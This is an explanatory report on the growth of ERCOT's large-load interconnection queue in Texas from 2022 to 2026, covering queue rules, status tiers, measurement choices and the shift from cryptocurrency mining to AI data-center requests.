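# ERCOT's large-load interconnection queue, from cryptocurrency mining to AI data centers

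## How a request enters the queue and what the total counts

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the power grid that serves about 90% of the state's electric load. Since 2022 it has kept a list of very large electricity users that have asked to connect, including cryptocurrency mines, hydrogen plants, factories and, above all in recent years, data centers. ERCOT publishes the total number of megawatts (MW) these projects have requested. The total was 17,376 MW in April 2022, according to *Large Load Interconnection Status* (Springer, 2023). By August 2026 it had reached an estimated 474 gigawatts (GW), or 474,000 MW, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). The total is a running count of requests, not a forecast, and ERCOT has changed what goes into it several times.

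The queue of August 2026 is more than five times the most power that the whole ERCOT grid has ever needed at one time. ERCOT (2026) provisionally puts that peak at 91,134 MW, reached on July 22, 2026. The US Energy Information Administration also reported it in *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record, exceeding 91 GW* (2026). The previous record, 85,508 MW on August 10, 2023, stood for almost three years, through most of the queue's growth.

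ERCOT keeps a separate queue for power plants that want to connect. At the end of July 2026, it held 1,906 active requests for 456,578 MW, close enough to the large-load total that the two are easy to confuse.

### From application to approval

A company that wants to connect a data center applies to a transmission provider, a utility such as Oncor or CenterPoint that owns high-voltage lines. The provider passes the request on to ERCOT, which has to keep the whole grid reliable. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), the state regulator, oversees ERCOT and approves its rules.

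Until 2022, each provider dealt with large customers on its own. ERCOT changed that on March 25, 2022 with a notice, *Interim Large Load Interconnection Process* (2022), effective the same day. More customers were asking for large amounts of power at short notice, and the law firm McGuireWoods, in *Crypto-Miners, Large Loads Subject to New Interim Interconnection Process in ERCOT* (2022), presumed that cryptocurrency miners were at least part of the reason.

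The interim process covered any new site expected to draw 75 MW or more within two years, and any existing site expected to add that much in the same period. For a co-located load, one built at the site of a power plant, the threshold was 20 MW. Projects that ERCOT had already studied in a completed planning assessment were exempt. A 1,000 MW campus due to open in 2026 was also exempt on paper, because its demand was more than two years away.

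ERCOT later set out the steps in *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). The customer told the provider how much power it wanted at its peak and from what date, and paid it a fee. Once the provider had the information it needed, it notified ERCOT, which gave the project an identifying number. At a kickoff meeting, the provider, ERCOT and any other affected utilities decided which studies the project needed, and the provider then carried them out. A steady-state analysis checks whether lines and transformers stay within their limits, including after a failure elsewhere on the grid. Stability studies examine how the grid behaves in the moments after a fault.

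ERCOT reviewed the results. In 2022 it aimed to do this in ten business days, according to McGuireWoods, but by 2025 it was warning that a review could take many weeks. If the full load needed new lines, ERCOT could let part of it connect before they were built. The customer then signed binding agreements with the provider, and ERCOT added the site to its computer model of the grid. After further checks, ERCOT gave approval to energize, which is permission to draw power.

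The Texas Tribune reported in June 2026 that a company only had to fill out an information form to join the queue. The article omits the utility's fee, but ERCOT's account of the interim process doesn't mention any need to own land or show financing at this stage. Requirements probably varied by utility, since ERCOT (2025) lists differences in how utilities handle requests among the problems with the process, which it had designed for 40 to 50 projects.

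Section 9 of ERCOT's Planning Guide, which the PUCT approved in May 2025, replaced the interim process on December 15, 2025. It ended the exemption for loads more than two years away and set a single threshold of 75 MW, whether or not the site has a power plant. Customers must now also file a schedule of the steps to full demand.

The new rules include deadlines that can shrink the queue. Under the interim process, no rule required a customer to start drawing power by a particular date. Now a customer has 180 days after ERCOT approves its studies to sign the agreements, give notice to proceed with construction and put up financial security. If the customer misses that deadline, ERCOT may warn the provider, and may treat the project as cancelled if the provider sends no update within 30 days. Most projects in the queue do not yet have approved studies, so the 180 days have not started for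 them.

Texas RE, the region's reliability monitor, reports on its *Large Load Development* page that the PUCT approved studying requests in groups instead of one by one in June 2026, but that ERCOT delayed the first group, Batch Zero, in August, when Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of the data centers in the queue.

### The five status tiers

ERCOT sorts the megawatts on its list into five tiers, which it defines in monthly slides such as those for March 2026, *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026):

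- No studies submitted: ERCOT tracks the project but does not yet have enough information to begin a review, because the transmission provider has not sent in its study. Megawatts that ERCOT reviewed and did not approve also go here.
- Under ERCOT review: the provider has sent in the study and ERCOT is reviewing it.
- Planning studies approved: ERCOT has approved the required studies.
- Approved to energize but not operational: ERCOT has cleared the project to draw power but has not observed it in operation.
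- Observed energized: ERCOT has cleared the project and has observed it drawing power. The number of megawatts in this tier is the highest consumption ERCOT has ever recorded at each site, added up across the sites.

A hypothetical company asks its provider for 500 MW. All 500 MW are listed under "no studies submitted" while the provider studies the request, then move to "under ERCOT review" when the study reaches ERCOT. ERCOT finds that the grid can reliably serve only 300 MW, and those 300 MW move up a tier. The other 200 MW return to "no studies submitted", even though the provider and ERCOT have studied them, and stay there until someone finds a way to connect them or the customer cancels. Later ERCOT clears the 300 MW, the site opens, and its consumption peaks at 220 MW.

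| Event | No studies submitted | Under ERCOT review | Planning studies approved | Approved, not operational | Observed energized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT lists the request | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Provider sends in its study | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| ERCOT approves 300 MW | 200 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| ERCOT clears 300 MW to draw power | 200 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 500 |
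| Site peaks at 220 MW | 200 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 220 | 500 |

The total falls only when a customer cancels or scales back a project, or when ERCOT removes a project from the queue. A refusal does not lower it, and finished sites stay on the list. On November 18, 2025, the observed energized tier held 5,302 MW, about 2% of the total.

The last row of the table rests on an inference. ERCOT's definitions suggest that whole projects move from one tier to the next, but its totals appear to split a single project's load between tiers. In July 2024 ERCOT had approved 5,479 MW to energize, which *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (Navarro Catalan, 2024) divided into 3,065 MW of observed peaks and 2,414 MW "remaining". If ERCOT still counts this way, some of the load in "approved to energize but not operational" is unused headroom at sites that are already running.

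The tiers have also changed since the list began. In September 2022, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status* (2022) used four other categories: in service, deferred, in study and planned. "In service" included projects that were not yet running if ERCOT had approved their studies and expected to clear the projects by their requested dates. In September 2024, "approved to energize" was still a single tier. The present five tiers were in use by March 2025, when Springer (2025) showed them at an industry workshop in *Large Loads in ERCOT*. A chart that follows one tier back to 2022 therefore combines different definitions.

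### Two ways of measuring consumption

ERCOT has two measures of how much power the approved sites draw, and they can differ by hundreds of megawatts. Suppose one site uses 100 MW at night and 40 MW in the afternoon, and another uses 50 MW at night and 90 MW in the afternoon. Their non-simultaneous peak is the sum of each site's own maximum, 100 plus 90, or 190 MW. Their simultaneous peak is the most they draw together, 150 MW at night. Power plants and lines have to handle the simultaneous peak. ERCOT uses the non-simultaneous peak to track how much of the approved load has come into operation, because it is a better guide to that.

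In April 2023 the non-simultaneous peak was 2,013 MW and the simultaneous peak was 1,795 MW, according to ERCOT (2023), which then called them non-coincident and coincident. In July 2024 they were 3,065 and 2,610 MW. By March 2026 they were nearly equal, at 3,883 and 3,801 MW. The sites may have started to run more steadily, but ERCOT had also changed the calculation. In 2024 it took each site's maximum "regardless of when that maximum occurred". By May 2025 it was taking each site's maximum within a single month, which left much less time for the sites to peak at different times.

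The two measures can move in opposite directions. In February 2026, the non-simultaneous peak fell to 3,998 MW while the simultaneous peak rose slightly to 3,846 MW, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026).

The observed energized tier still counts each load at its all-time maximum, which is why it was 5,302 MW in November 2025, while the monthly figures for early 2026 were below 4,000 MW. A cryptocurrency mine that peaked at 200 MW and now draws half that counts as 200 MW in the tier and 100 MW in the monthly figure.

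ERCOT's record peak of 85,508 MW, set in August 2023, was the demand of the whole grid in one hour. The queue total adds up the maximum demand each customer has requested, whether or not those maxima would fall in the same hour. Even if developers built every project in the queue, the grid would not have to serve the full total at once.

### Opening dates and the size of the total

Each request includes the date the customer wants power, so the total depends heavily on how many years ahead it covers. ERCOT's chart of June 2, 2025 has a column for each year, which also includes everything due in earlier years. *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue*, a reproduction of the chart by the law firm White & Case, gives the value of each column.

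| Year | Requested load due by then (MW) | Share of the 2023 record peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5,239 | 6% |
| 2025 | 18,188 | 21% |
| 2026 | 37,176 | 43% |
| 2027 | 83,437 | 98% |
| 2028 | 125,786 | 147% |
| 2029 | 144,269 | 169% |
| 2030 | 156,062 | 183% |

The headline figure came from the last column, and ERCOT (2025) described the queue that month as approximately 156,000 MW. It would be equally accurate to say that customers wanted 37 GW by 2026, less than half the record peak, or 156 GW by 2030, almost twice the record. More than half of the total was due in 2027 and 2028.

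Some projects have no date. In 2022 ERCOT put these in the final column of its chart, together with megawatts it had held back and saw no clear path to approving. In July 2024 it still assigned undated projects to the last day of the final year. If it did the same in June 2025, they made up at most 11,793 MW, the difference between the 2029 and 2030 columns.

Totals from late 2022 to late 2025 cover roughly comparable periods, because ERCOT's list reached between four and six years ahead throughout. The notice of March 2022 covered demand within two years, and the formal change came with Section 9 in December 2025, but ERCOT had been looking further ahead almost from the start. Its chart of September 2022 ran to 2027. In July 2024 it extended the list to projects due in 2028, and the June 2025 chart ran to 2030. By that October the requested dates reached the end of 2031, with most customers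 hoping to start by mid-2028, as Henry reported for Texas RE in *Large Load Update*. The larger break came in 2026, when ERCOT began to count ahead to 2036.

The July 2024 extension gives a rough idea of how much one more year can add to the total, which rose by 4,196 MW that month to 47,879 MW. ERCOT attributed the increase to new projects, partly offset by cancellations, and did not say how much came from the extra year. The increase was small compared with later growth.

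Applying the original two-year test to the June 2025 list gives a figure between 37 and 83 GW, because two years ahead was mid-2027, which falls between the 2026 and 2027 columns. The April 2022 total was about 17 GW. Requests for power within two years had therefore at least doubled, and may have grown almost fivefold, while the headline total had grown ninefold. A good part of the rise in the headline total comes from customers asking for power further in the future.

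### What the list leaves out

The total also depends on ERCOT's paperwork. In late 2022 ERCOT asked the transmission providers for information about their projects, hired a contractor to help with the list and moved it to software that gave each project a unique identifier, as it reported in *Large Load Interconnection Status* (2023). A month later it removed "another duplicate". In October 2023 Springer reported that ERCOT had taken cancelled projects off the list after conversations with the providers. Those projects had counted toward the total until then. Processing delays can also lower the total. The March 2026 figure left out 137 new submissions, for about 140,000 MW by 2036, that ERCOT was still processing.

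ERCOT's rule for its public report limits the total to loads of 75 MW or more that were seeking a connection on or after March 25, 2022. Two 70 MW data centers at separate locations therefore add nothing to the total, while a single 140 MW site adds 140 MW. The total also excludes large customers that were connected before the process began, such as older refineries and steel mills. The interim process included co-located loads between 20 and 75 MW, but Section 9 no longer covers them.

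That rule, which the PUCT approved on July 31, 2025, came from representatives of residential consumers and the state's Office of Public Utility Counsel. It requires ERCOT to publish a monthly breakdown of requests by region, transmission provider, customer type, size, status and requested date. It does not allow ERCOT to name projects. ERCOT's *Board Report* (2025) explains that customer information belongs to the customer and is confidential. ERCOT should report a customer type separately only if it has at least five members; otherwise, ERCOT can leave the category blank or merge it with others. An outsider who sees two 500 MW requests in West Texas cannot tell from these figures whether they come from two companies or from one that has asked twice.

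## 2022 to early 2024: cryptocurrency mines, hydrogen plants and the first 40 gigawatts

Before 2022, ERCOT had little need for a separate list of large customers. Most were industrial plants that took three years or more to connect, so ERCOT could include them in its ordinary planning studies. They also seldom changed their consumption when power prices changed. *ERCOT Experience With Flexibility in Large Loads* (Springer, 2023) contrasted them with a new group, "mostly cryptomining, data centers, some oil field load", that wanted power within months.

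A cryptocurrency mine consists of many identical computers that earn bitcoin by performing calculations. It can open quickly because its owner can install the computers in batches. After China banned mining in 2021, Texas attracted miners with cheap power and favorable regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Texas’s Crypto Mining Boom Is Starting to Look More Like a Bust*.

Mines can also shut down quickly. Each has a break-even price, above which its electricity costs more than the bitcoin it earns. *Integrating Large Flexible Loads While Maintaining Grid Reliability* (Springer, 2023) reports that in 2022 this price ranged from $68 to $308 per megawatt-hour for one common machine. When power prices pass that level, several mines may switch off within minutes. ERCOT must balance supply and demand from moment to moment, and a sudden drop in demand of hundreds of megawatts makes that harder.

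ERCOT studied 18 large flexible sites from October 2022 to August 2023. On average, they cut their power use in 74% of the five-minute intervals with high prices (Springer, 2023, *Integrating Large, Flexible Loads*). Weighted by size, the average was 66%, because the larger sites cut back less often.

ERCOT set up its interim process because of the short timelines, not the flexibility, according to Springer. ERCOT first presented its counts to the Large Flexible Load Task Force, which was named for that flexibility. ERCOT's Technical Advisory Committee, which represents companies and consumers in the Texas power market, approved the task force on March 30, 2022, five days after the interim process began, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Technical Advisory Committee Briefs* (2022). Under ERCOT's *Large Flexible Load Task Force Charter* (2022), a member of ERCOT's staff led the public meetings,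 and the group could make recommendations but held no votes.

More than 250 people took part in the second meeting, according to Husch Blackwell's *ERCOT, Market Participants, and Bitcoin Miners Become Acquainted at Second Task Force*. The task force is now inactive. In April 2025, ERCOT chartered the Large Load Working Group, whose name omits "flexible", to work on the same subject.

### Five months of growth, then a plateau

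The totals below come from the slides ERCOT showed the task force. The last column gives the revised figure where ERCOT later changed a total.

| Date of count | Queue total as first published (MW) | Revised total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2022 | 17,376 | |
| May 16, 2022 | 20,986 | |
| June 20, 2022 | 23,936 | |
| July 18, 2022 | 26,774 | |
| August 22, 2022 | 35,142 | |
| September 26, 2022 | 38,142 | |
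| October 20, 2022 | 37,323 | 36,598 |
| December 6, 2022 | 36,254 | |
| January 20, 2023 | 38,143 | |
| March 2023 | 39,351 | |
| May 2023 | 41,766 | |
| August 2023 | 42,546 | |
| September 2023 | 41,448 | 39,559 |
| October 2023 | 39,336 | |
| December 2023 | 39,238 | |
| January 2024 | 39,271 | |

The total more than doubled in the five months to September 2022, with two-fifths of the increase coming between July 18 and August 22. Nearly all of the growth was in standalone projects, which rose from 12,190 to 31,449 MW, while co-located load rose from 5,186 to 6,693 MW. For the next sixteen months the total stayed between 36 and 43 GW, and in January 2024 it was 3% higher than in September 2022. By March 2024 it had risen slightly to 40,808 MW (Neel, 2024, *Large Load Interconnection Status & Analytics Update*).

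Customers kept applying throughout the plateau, while other projects left the list. In the autumn of 2022, cancellations and the removal of a duplicate outweighed new requests. Springer noted that new requests had brought the total back to its September 2022 level by January 2023. Springer reported about 1,700 MW of new requests in March, and ERCOT's later updates listed about 300 MW more in April, 2,000 MW in May and 1,200 MW by early August.

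A larger clear-out followed in 2023. In May, Springer announced that ERCOT would ask the transmission providers whether projects that had not moved forward in several months still belonged in the queue. The total fell by 3,308 MW between August and December as ERCOT removed cancelled projects. Because new requests were still arriving, more than 3,308 MW must have left the queue.

The review probably also explains why the September 2023 total changed. Springer first gave it as 41,448 MW, then in October as 39,559 MW, a cut of 1,889 MW. ERCOT did not give a reason, but it may have backdated the removal of cancelled projects. It did not revise the August figure, so the peak of 42,546 MW may include projects that customers had already abandoned.

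The October 2022 total also changed, from 37,323 MW when Springer first reported it to 36,598 MW in slides from February 2023 onward. These revisions are small compared with the growth in 2022, but they are as large as many of the monthly changes during the plateau.

The slump in cryptocurrency may have led to some of the cancellations, although ERCOT did not say so. At first the queue kept growing despite the slump, doubling while bitcoin fell, according to Utility Dive, from more than $37,000 at the end of April 2022 to around $20,000 at the end of August. By the end of the year, miners were running short of cash. Bloomberg reported that Compute North had filed for bankruptcy with a 600 MW site under construction, and that Argo Blockchain, which had planned an 800 MW site, had warned that it might have to stop operating.

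Applying was also cheap because ERCOT charged no fee of its own. Springer listed "many duplicate/frivolous requests" as a consequence. Some customers sized their requests to test how much power a location could supply. ERCOT had no way to tell which projects were real. The Texas Blockchain Council, the miners' trade group, said in CoinDesk's *The End of the Texas Bitcoin Mining Gold Rush* that companies sometimes applied twice for the same project.

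### What the requests were for

At first ERCOT described almost the whole queue as cryptocurrency mining. Its interim chief executive, Brad Jones, said in April 2022 that miners had inquired about connecting roughly 17 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Miners’ Electricity Use in Texas Would Equal Another Houston*. In August ERCOT put the miners' requests at up to 33 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Crypto-Mining Rush May Need as Much Power as Entire State*. All large loads in the queue that month totaled about 35 GW.

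ERCOT did not yet have good information about the projects. In August 2022, Springer reported that 9.8 GW of the load on ERCOT's list had no target date and proposed a survey to fill the gaps. ERCOT sent the survey to transmission providers that November, and Springer presented the results in February 2023. The providers were studying 48.5 GW of load at sites of 75 MW or more.

| Type of load | Under study by providers (MW) | Share |
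|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | 20,502 | 42% |
| Data centers | 15,233 | 31% |
| Hydrogen production | 10,599 | 22% |
| Other | 1,963 | 4% |
| Unknown | 270 | 1% |

The queue held 37.7 GW at the time. Even if every mining project in the survey was also in the queue, mining would have made up only about 54% of it. The distinction between mines and data centers was not always clear. Lancium, which had two sites of more than 1 GW in Texas, told Bloomberg that it expected to host high-performance computing as well as miners.

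Most projects appeared in both the survey and the queue. The survey figure was higher mainly because the providers were also studying projects that wanted power too far in the future for the interim process. Springer put the hydrogen plants in this group, along with plants that would make electrofuels (synthetic fuels produced with electricity). Their 10,599 MW is close to the 10.8 GW gap between the survey and the queue. The comparison is approximate because ERCOT was also tracking a few projects that the providers did not report, possibly because customers had cancelled them. Still, hydrogen was more than a fifth of what the providers were studying and probably only a small part of ERCOT's first 40 GW.

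Many of the projects in the survey were at an early stage. The providers had sent ERCOT studies for 20.5 GW of load of all types, coincidentally the same as the figure for mining. Only 4.8 GW had both a signed agreement with a provider and a place in ERCOT's models of the future grid. The survey also found 464 MW of cryptocurrency mines already running at sites below 75 MW, which were too small for the queue.

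If the providers classified their projects correctly, oil-field load was only a small part of the survey total, at most the 2,233 MW in the "other" and "unknown" categories. Yet oil and gas companies in the Permian Basin, the main oil region of West Texas, were planning to use far more electricity, partly to meet their targets for cutting emissions. S&P Global (2022) projected that their demand would rise from 4.2 GW on the grid in 2022 to 17.2 GW by 2032, including 11.9 GW in ERCOT's territory. Demand had recently been growing by only 300 to 350 MW a year.

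ERCOT planned for most of this growth through regional forecasts, separately from the queue. In the Permian Basin, the large loads in the queue added to demand from the oil fields. ERCOT's 2021 study of the region included no large load outside oil and gas. Its 2023 study included 4,236 MW of such load by 2029, and ERCOT's *Reliability Plan For The Permian Basin Region* (2024) included 11,695 MW by 2030. The forecast for oil and gas, homes and businesses combined stayed near 12 GW in both the 2023 study and the 2024 plan.

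### How much was running

In May 2023, when the queue stood at 41,766 MW, ERCOT had approved 2,620 MW to energize. The most it had seen those sites draw at once was 1,801 MW, according to Springer, or about 4% of the queue. A year earlier, ERCOT had told Bloomberg to expect 5 to 6 GW of new demand from miners alone by mid-2023, about three times what large loads of every kind actually drew.

The Texas Blockchain Council's forecast also appears to have been too high. In August 2022 the council expected about 5 GW of mining in the state by the end of 2023, according to CoinDesk. In December 2023 the non-simultaneous peak of the sites ERCOT had approved was 2,432 MW. That figure excludes small mines and those connected before the interim process began, but they probably don't account for the whole difference.

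ERCOT expected far less demand than the full queue implied. "Not all of this load will ever be built," Springer said in June 2023. According to Springer, ERCOT's 2022 long-term forecast assumed that large flexible loads would grow by 700 MW a year, to about 5,000 MW connected by 2027, or about an eighth of the queue. ERCOT also assumed that these sites would use only 10% of their total demand at the grid's summer peak, because they had cut back at such times in 2022. They would therefore add only about 500 MW to the peak.

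Approved load rose faster in late 2023 than ERCOT first realized. In January 2024, Springer's team reported that ERCOT had put several projects in the wrong tier. Correcting the error raised the approved load for December 2023 from 3,188 to 4,479 MW but didn't change the queue total. The simultaneous peak had reached 2,349 MW by January, a little over half of the corrected December figure.

The correction also weakens ERCOT's October 2023 warning. Springer said that only 507 MW had requested approval to energize in six months, while 11.7 GW with approved studies had not yet done so. On the corrected figures, approved load rose by 1,356 MW over the same period, and 10.9 GW was waiting. Some of the waiting projects had stalled, though. In January 2024 the load with approved studies fell to 9,327 MW, after transmission providers told ERCOT that customers had cancelled or indefinitely delayed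 several projects.

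## Mid-2024 to 2026: data centers and the rise past 400 gigawatts

The plateau ended in June 2024, when the queue rose to 43,683 MW from 41,492 MW in May, passing its August 2023 peak for the first time. According to Neel, the increase came from new projects. More than half of it was co-located load, which rose by 1,290 MW. In July, standalone projects added 4,875 MW, while co-located load fell by 679 MW.

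ERCOT also extended its list by a year that July, which may explain part of the increase. But the queue kept growing just as fast without another extension. Navarro Catalan reported another 4,636 MW in August, and ERCOT's September slides showed 4,439 MW more, bringing the total to about 57 GW.

The queue grew much faster in 2025, from 63 GW in December 2024 to 156 GW in June 2025 (ERCOT, 2025). Most of the later totals come from slides by three ERCOT executives: Hobbs's *System Planning and Weatherization Update* (2025), Vegas's *ERCOT Update* (2026) and Billo's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026). Utility Dive reported a slightly newer figure that Hobbs gave the board in person in December 2025.

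| Date of count | Queue total (GW) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 41.5 | Navarro Catalan |
| June 2024 | 43.7 | Navarro Catalan |
| July 2024 | 47.9 | Navarro Catalan |
| August 2024 | 52.5 | Sum of monthly changes |
| September 2024 | 57.0 | Sum of monthly changes |
| December 2024 | 63 | ERCOT |
| June 2, 2025 | 156 | White & Case |
| August 2025 | 188 | S&P Global |
| September 2, 2025 | 189 | Hobbs |
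| October 2025 | 205 | ERCOT |
| November 18, 2025 | 226 | Hobbs |
| December 9, 2025 | 233 | Utility Dive |
| March 26, 2026 | 410 | Vegas |
| Late May 2026 | 438 | Billo |
| Early August 2026 | 474 (estimate) | Walton |

The 438 GW count dates from late May. News reports sometimes give it as a June figure because ERCOT's board met on June 1 and 2 and the PUCT approved the Batch Zero rules later that month.

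### Conflicting figures for late 2025

Accounts of how fast the queue grew in 2025 start from different baselines. The better-supported figure for the end of 2024 is 63 GW, which ERCOT gave in its July 2025 newsletter and Hobbs repeated that December. Henry, summarizing a presentation Hobbs gave in October 2025, wrote that the load under study had nearly tripled in 11 months from just under 72 GW, which would date the lower figure to November 2024. If both figures measured the same thing, the queue would have grown from 57 GW in September to 72 GW in November, then lost 9 GW within weeks. The 72 GW figure probably came from a later count or included projects due further in the future.

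The 270% growth figure has a third baseline. In Hobbs's slides, it refers only to load due by 2030, which grew by 142 GW in 2025. If 142 GW was a 270% increase, this load must have grown from about 53 GW at the start of the year to about 195 GW by November. The remaining 31 GW or so of the November queue was due later. Wang (2025), in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*, applied the 270% to the whole queue, which had grown by 259%, from 63 to 226 GW.

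Latitude Media described the same growth as "nearly quadruple". The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because 270% growth makes something 3.7 times as large. The whole queue was 3.6 times as large in November as at the end of 2024. The "almost 300%" that Utility Dive attributed to Hobbs is a loose rounding, since growth from December 2024 was 270% even with the newer total of 233 GW.

Sources also disagree about the share of data centers in the queue in November 2025. Hobbs put it at about 73%, and Wang at 72.9% of 225.8 GW. Latitude Media reported 77% for data centers aiming to connect by 2030. That could be the share within the nearer-term part of the queue, or it may be a mix-up with Hobbs's slides, where 77% is the share of solar and storage among requests from power plants. The 73% figure is safer, and including sites that combine data centers with mining raises it only to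 74%.

### The jump of March 2026

On March 13, 2026, ERCOT reported that cancellations had shrunk the queue slightly since February. On March 26, the total was 410 GW, after ERCOT added 137 submissions, for about 140 GW by 2036, that it had still been processing on March 13.

The full increase in the queue was larger than 140 GW. An independent compilation of 30 ERCOT slide decks, lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, puts it at 172 GW, so the queue was about 238 GW just before. Other new requests may explain some of the remaining 32 GW. According to Billo's April update, ERCOT received 198 requests in the first quarter of 2026, 61 more than the 137. ERCOT may also have raised its preliminary estimate of 140 GW after processing the submissions.

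RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the jump to "a slew" of requests through Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas-Fort Worth and much of West Texas. It is unclear how many of the 137 submissions were Oncor's. If Oncor passed on a backlog of requests all at once, that would explain the sudden increase, since hundreds of developers acting separately would probably have produced a smoother rise.

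Customers who want power more than two years in the future also lost their exemption from the process in December 2025, so providers may have been submitting projects they had known about for some time. ERCOT filed its Batch Zero proposal on March 4, and some developers may have wanted a place on the list before the proposal took effect. Neither explanation is confirmed.

The March increase was large even compared with the rapid growth before and after it. The queue grew by about 4 GW a month in the summer of 2024 and by about 15 GW a month from December 2024 to November 2025. It then gained only about 5 GW in total between December 9, 2025 and early March 2026, before returning to about 15 GW a month between late March and early August. On a chart of the totals, demand therefore appears to stall over the winter and then jump in March, but some of the March requests had probably reached the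 providers earlier.

### From mining to data centers

ERCOT's totals and percentages together show how much of the growth came from data centers.

| Date | Queue total (GW) | Data center share | Data centers (GW) | Everything else (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2025 | 189 | 69% | 130 | 59 |
| October 2025 | 205 | 70% | 144 | 61 |
| November 18, 2025 | 226 | 73% | 165 | 61 |
| March 26, 2026 | 410 | 87% | 357 | 53 |

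The shares are rounded, so the last two columns could be off by a gigawatt or two. Even so, data centers accounted for all of the net growth between November and March. They grew by about 192 GW and everything else shrank by about 8 GW, so the queue grew by 184 GW. Customers may have cancelled other projects, or ERCOT may have reclassified some of them as data centers. Data centers' share of the queue then changed little, and was still "almost 90%" in June 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*).

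Wang reported that cryptocurrency mining made up 8.8% of the queue in November 2025 and combined sites another 1.2%. Hydrogen and industrial projects made up the rest, about 17%.

The queue includes about 20 GW of mining load (8.8% of 226 GW), roughly as much as ERCOT's survey found in early 2023. Mining's share is small because data centers grew from 15 to 165 GW over the same period. The survey and the queue covered somewhat different projects, and many individual mines have surely come and gone in between.

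### ERCOT's account of two waves

On April 1, 2026, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, showed a Texas Senate committee a chart of requests by submission quarter. Its captions describe an initial wave, a period with few requests each quarter, and then a "rush of requests for AI Data Center loads seeking firm service". Firm service means power that the grid operator does not cut when demand is high.

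ERCOT's counts of requests fit this account. Hobbs listed 152 requests for the three years from 2022 to 2024 and 225 for 2025 up to mid-November. The first quarter of 2026 brought 198, three times the monthly rate of 2025. The 2022–2024 count may understate the first wave, however, if ERCOT left out projects that customers had since cancelled.

The change from flexible to firm customers also affects how much each megawatt in the queue adds to peak demand. In 2022, ERCOT assumed that flexible loads would use 10% of their demand at the summer peak, so a 1,000 MW mine would add 100 MW. A data center of the same size that runs through the peak could add several times as much, even if it never reaches its full requested demand.

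Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, gives ERCOT tools to curtail new large loads when supply is tight, even if they have firm service. ERCOT also warned in late 2025 that some large loads can disconnect rapidly on their own after a minor dip in voltage, and that its models did not fully capture this behavior. ERCOT can have a sudden surplus of power when a mine shuts down to save money or a data center disconnects to protect its equipment.

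### Size, dates and location

In October 2025, 80 of the requests were for more than 1 GW each, according to Henry. Together they must have totaled more than 80 GW, or about two-fifths of the queue. The 137 submissions of early 2026 were larger on average, at about 1,020 MW each. That is more than twice the 459 MW that Pin Oak Peaking Energy Center, a gas plant Billo mentions as newly approved for commercial operation, can produce.

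Large requests make the total more volatile. At the start of the first wave, cancelling a 100 MW mine reduced the queue by about half a percent. Today a developer can reduce it by nearly 1% by dropping four 1 GW campuses, or increase it by as much by applying for the same 1 GW campus at four sites.

About 195 of the 226 GW in the queue in November 2025 was due by 2030. ERCOT described the March submissions as 140 GW "by 2036", which does not show how much of that load customers want this decade. Much less load is close to connecting. According to Billo, the latest quarterly stability assessment, a check ERCOT runs shortly before projects connect, included about 3.9 GW of large load due to energize in the last quarter of 2026.

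ERCOT says many of the new projects are targeting West Texas and the Dallas-Fort Worth area. West Texas was already important in the first wave. In September 2024, the West zone held slightly more than half of the load that ERCOT had approved to energize (2,854 of 5,496 MW).

Studies take longer when many projects apply in the same region. If a provider has shown that the local lines can serve a 500 MW data center and another developer then applies for 1,000 MW nearby, the first result no longer holds. If the first site is not yet running, its provider has to study it again. Vegas told the senators that this can happen repeatedly to the same project and delay it by years. In August 2025, studies were under review for 82 of the 188 GW in the queue, according to S&P Global.

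### Why AI developers chose Texas

Several conditions favored Texas, although ERCOT's figures do not include customers' reasons for choosing it. One condition was how quickly the state was adding power plants. About 23 GW of new generation joined the grid in 2024 and 2025, according to Hobbs, and another 9.9 GW had completed ERCOT's reviews for the first half of 2026. Most of this was solar power and batteries, which are less suited to a data center that runs all night.

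The state was also trying to add gas plants and long-distance lines. The Texas Energy Fund, created in 2023, offers low-interest loans and grants for new gas plants, although Latitude Media reported that at least eight projects had withdrawn by November 2025. Gas projects in ERCOT's queue of power plants grew from 26 GW in October 2024 to 61 GW in February 2026. Texas is developing a network of 765-kilovolt lines, starting in the Permian Basin. Oncor expects to complete one line of about 180 miles by December 2028, Utility Dive reported.

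Applying was also easy because customers did not have to meet any standard disclosure requirements. Latitude Media reported that industry experts suspected large technology companies of submitting many requests at once to see which succeeded. Some of the surge may therefore have occurred because a request in Texas cost little compared with what a connection was worth.

Mining companies had their own reasons to move into AI. In April 2024, bitcoin's scheduled "halving" cut in half the new coins that miners earn for each block of transactions, while their electricity costs stayed the same. Many miners also held sites with large grid connections, which a new AI developer might wait years to get. They could lease these sites to AI companies for a steady income that did not depend on the price of bitcoin. Besides new computers, a converted site needs more cooling and a more dependable power supply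 than mining requires.

The campus at Abilene in West Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate program, links cryptocurrency mining to AI. Lancium, which in 2022 expected to host both miners and high-performance computing, developed the site. Crusoe, a company that started out mining bitcoin with waste gas from oil fields, is building data centers there with a planned demand of about 1.2 GW. Oracle leases them to run computing for OpenAI. Mara has taken a similar path. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) describes it as both a bitcoin miner and a developer of hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies use.

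### How far "data center" means AI

ERCOT has no separate category for AI. Its November 2025 breakdown lists data centers, cryptocurrency mines, sites that combine the two, hydrogen production and industrial projects. A data center that trains AI models is counted with those that store bank records or stream video. The 87% therefore covers more than AI, and Vegas's caption about AI is ERCOT's interpretation of the rush.

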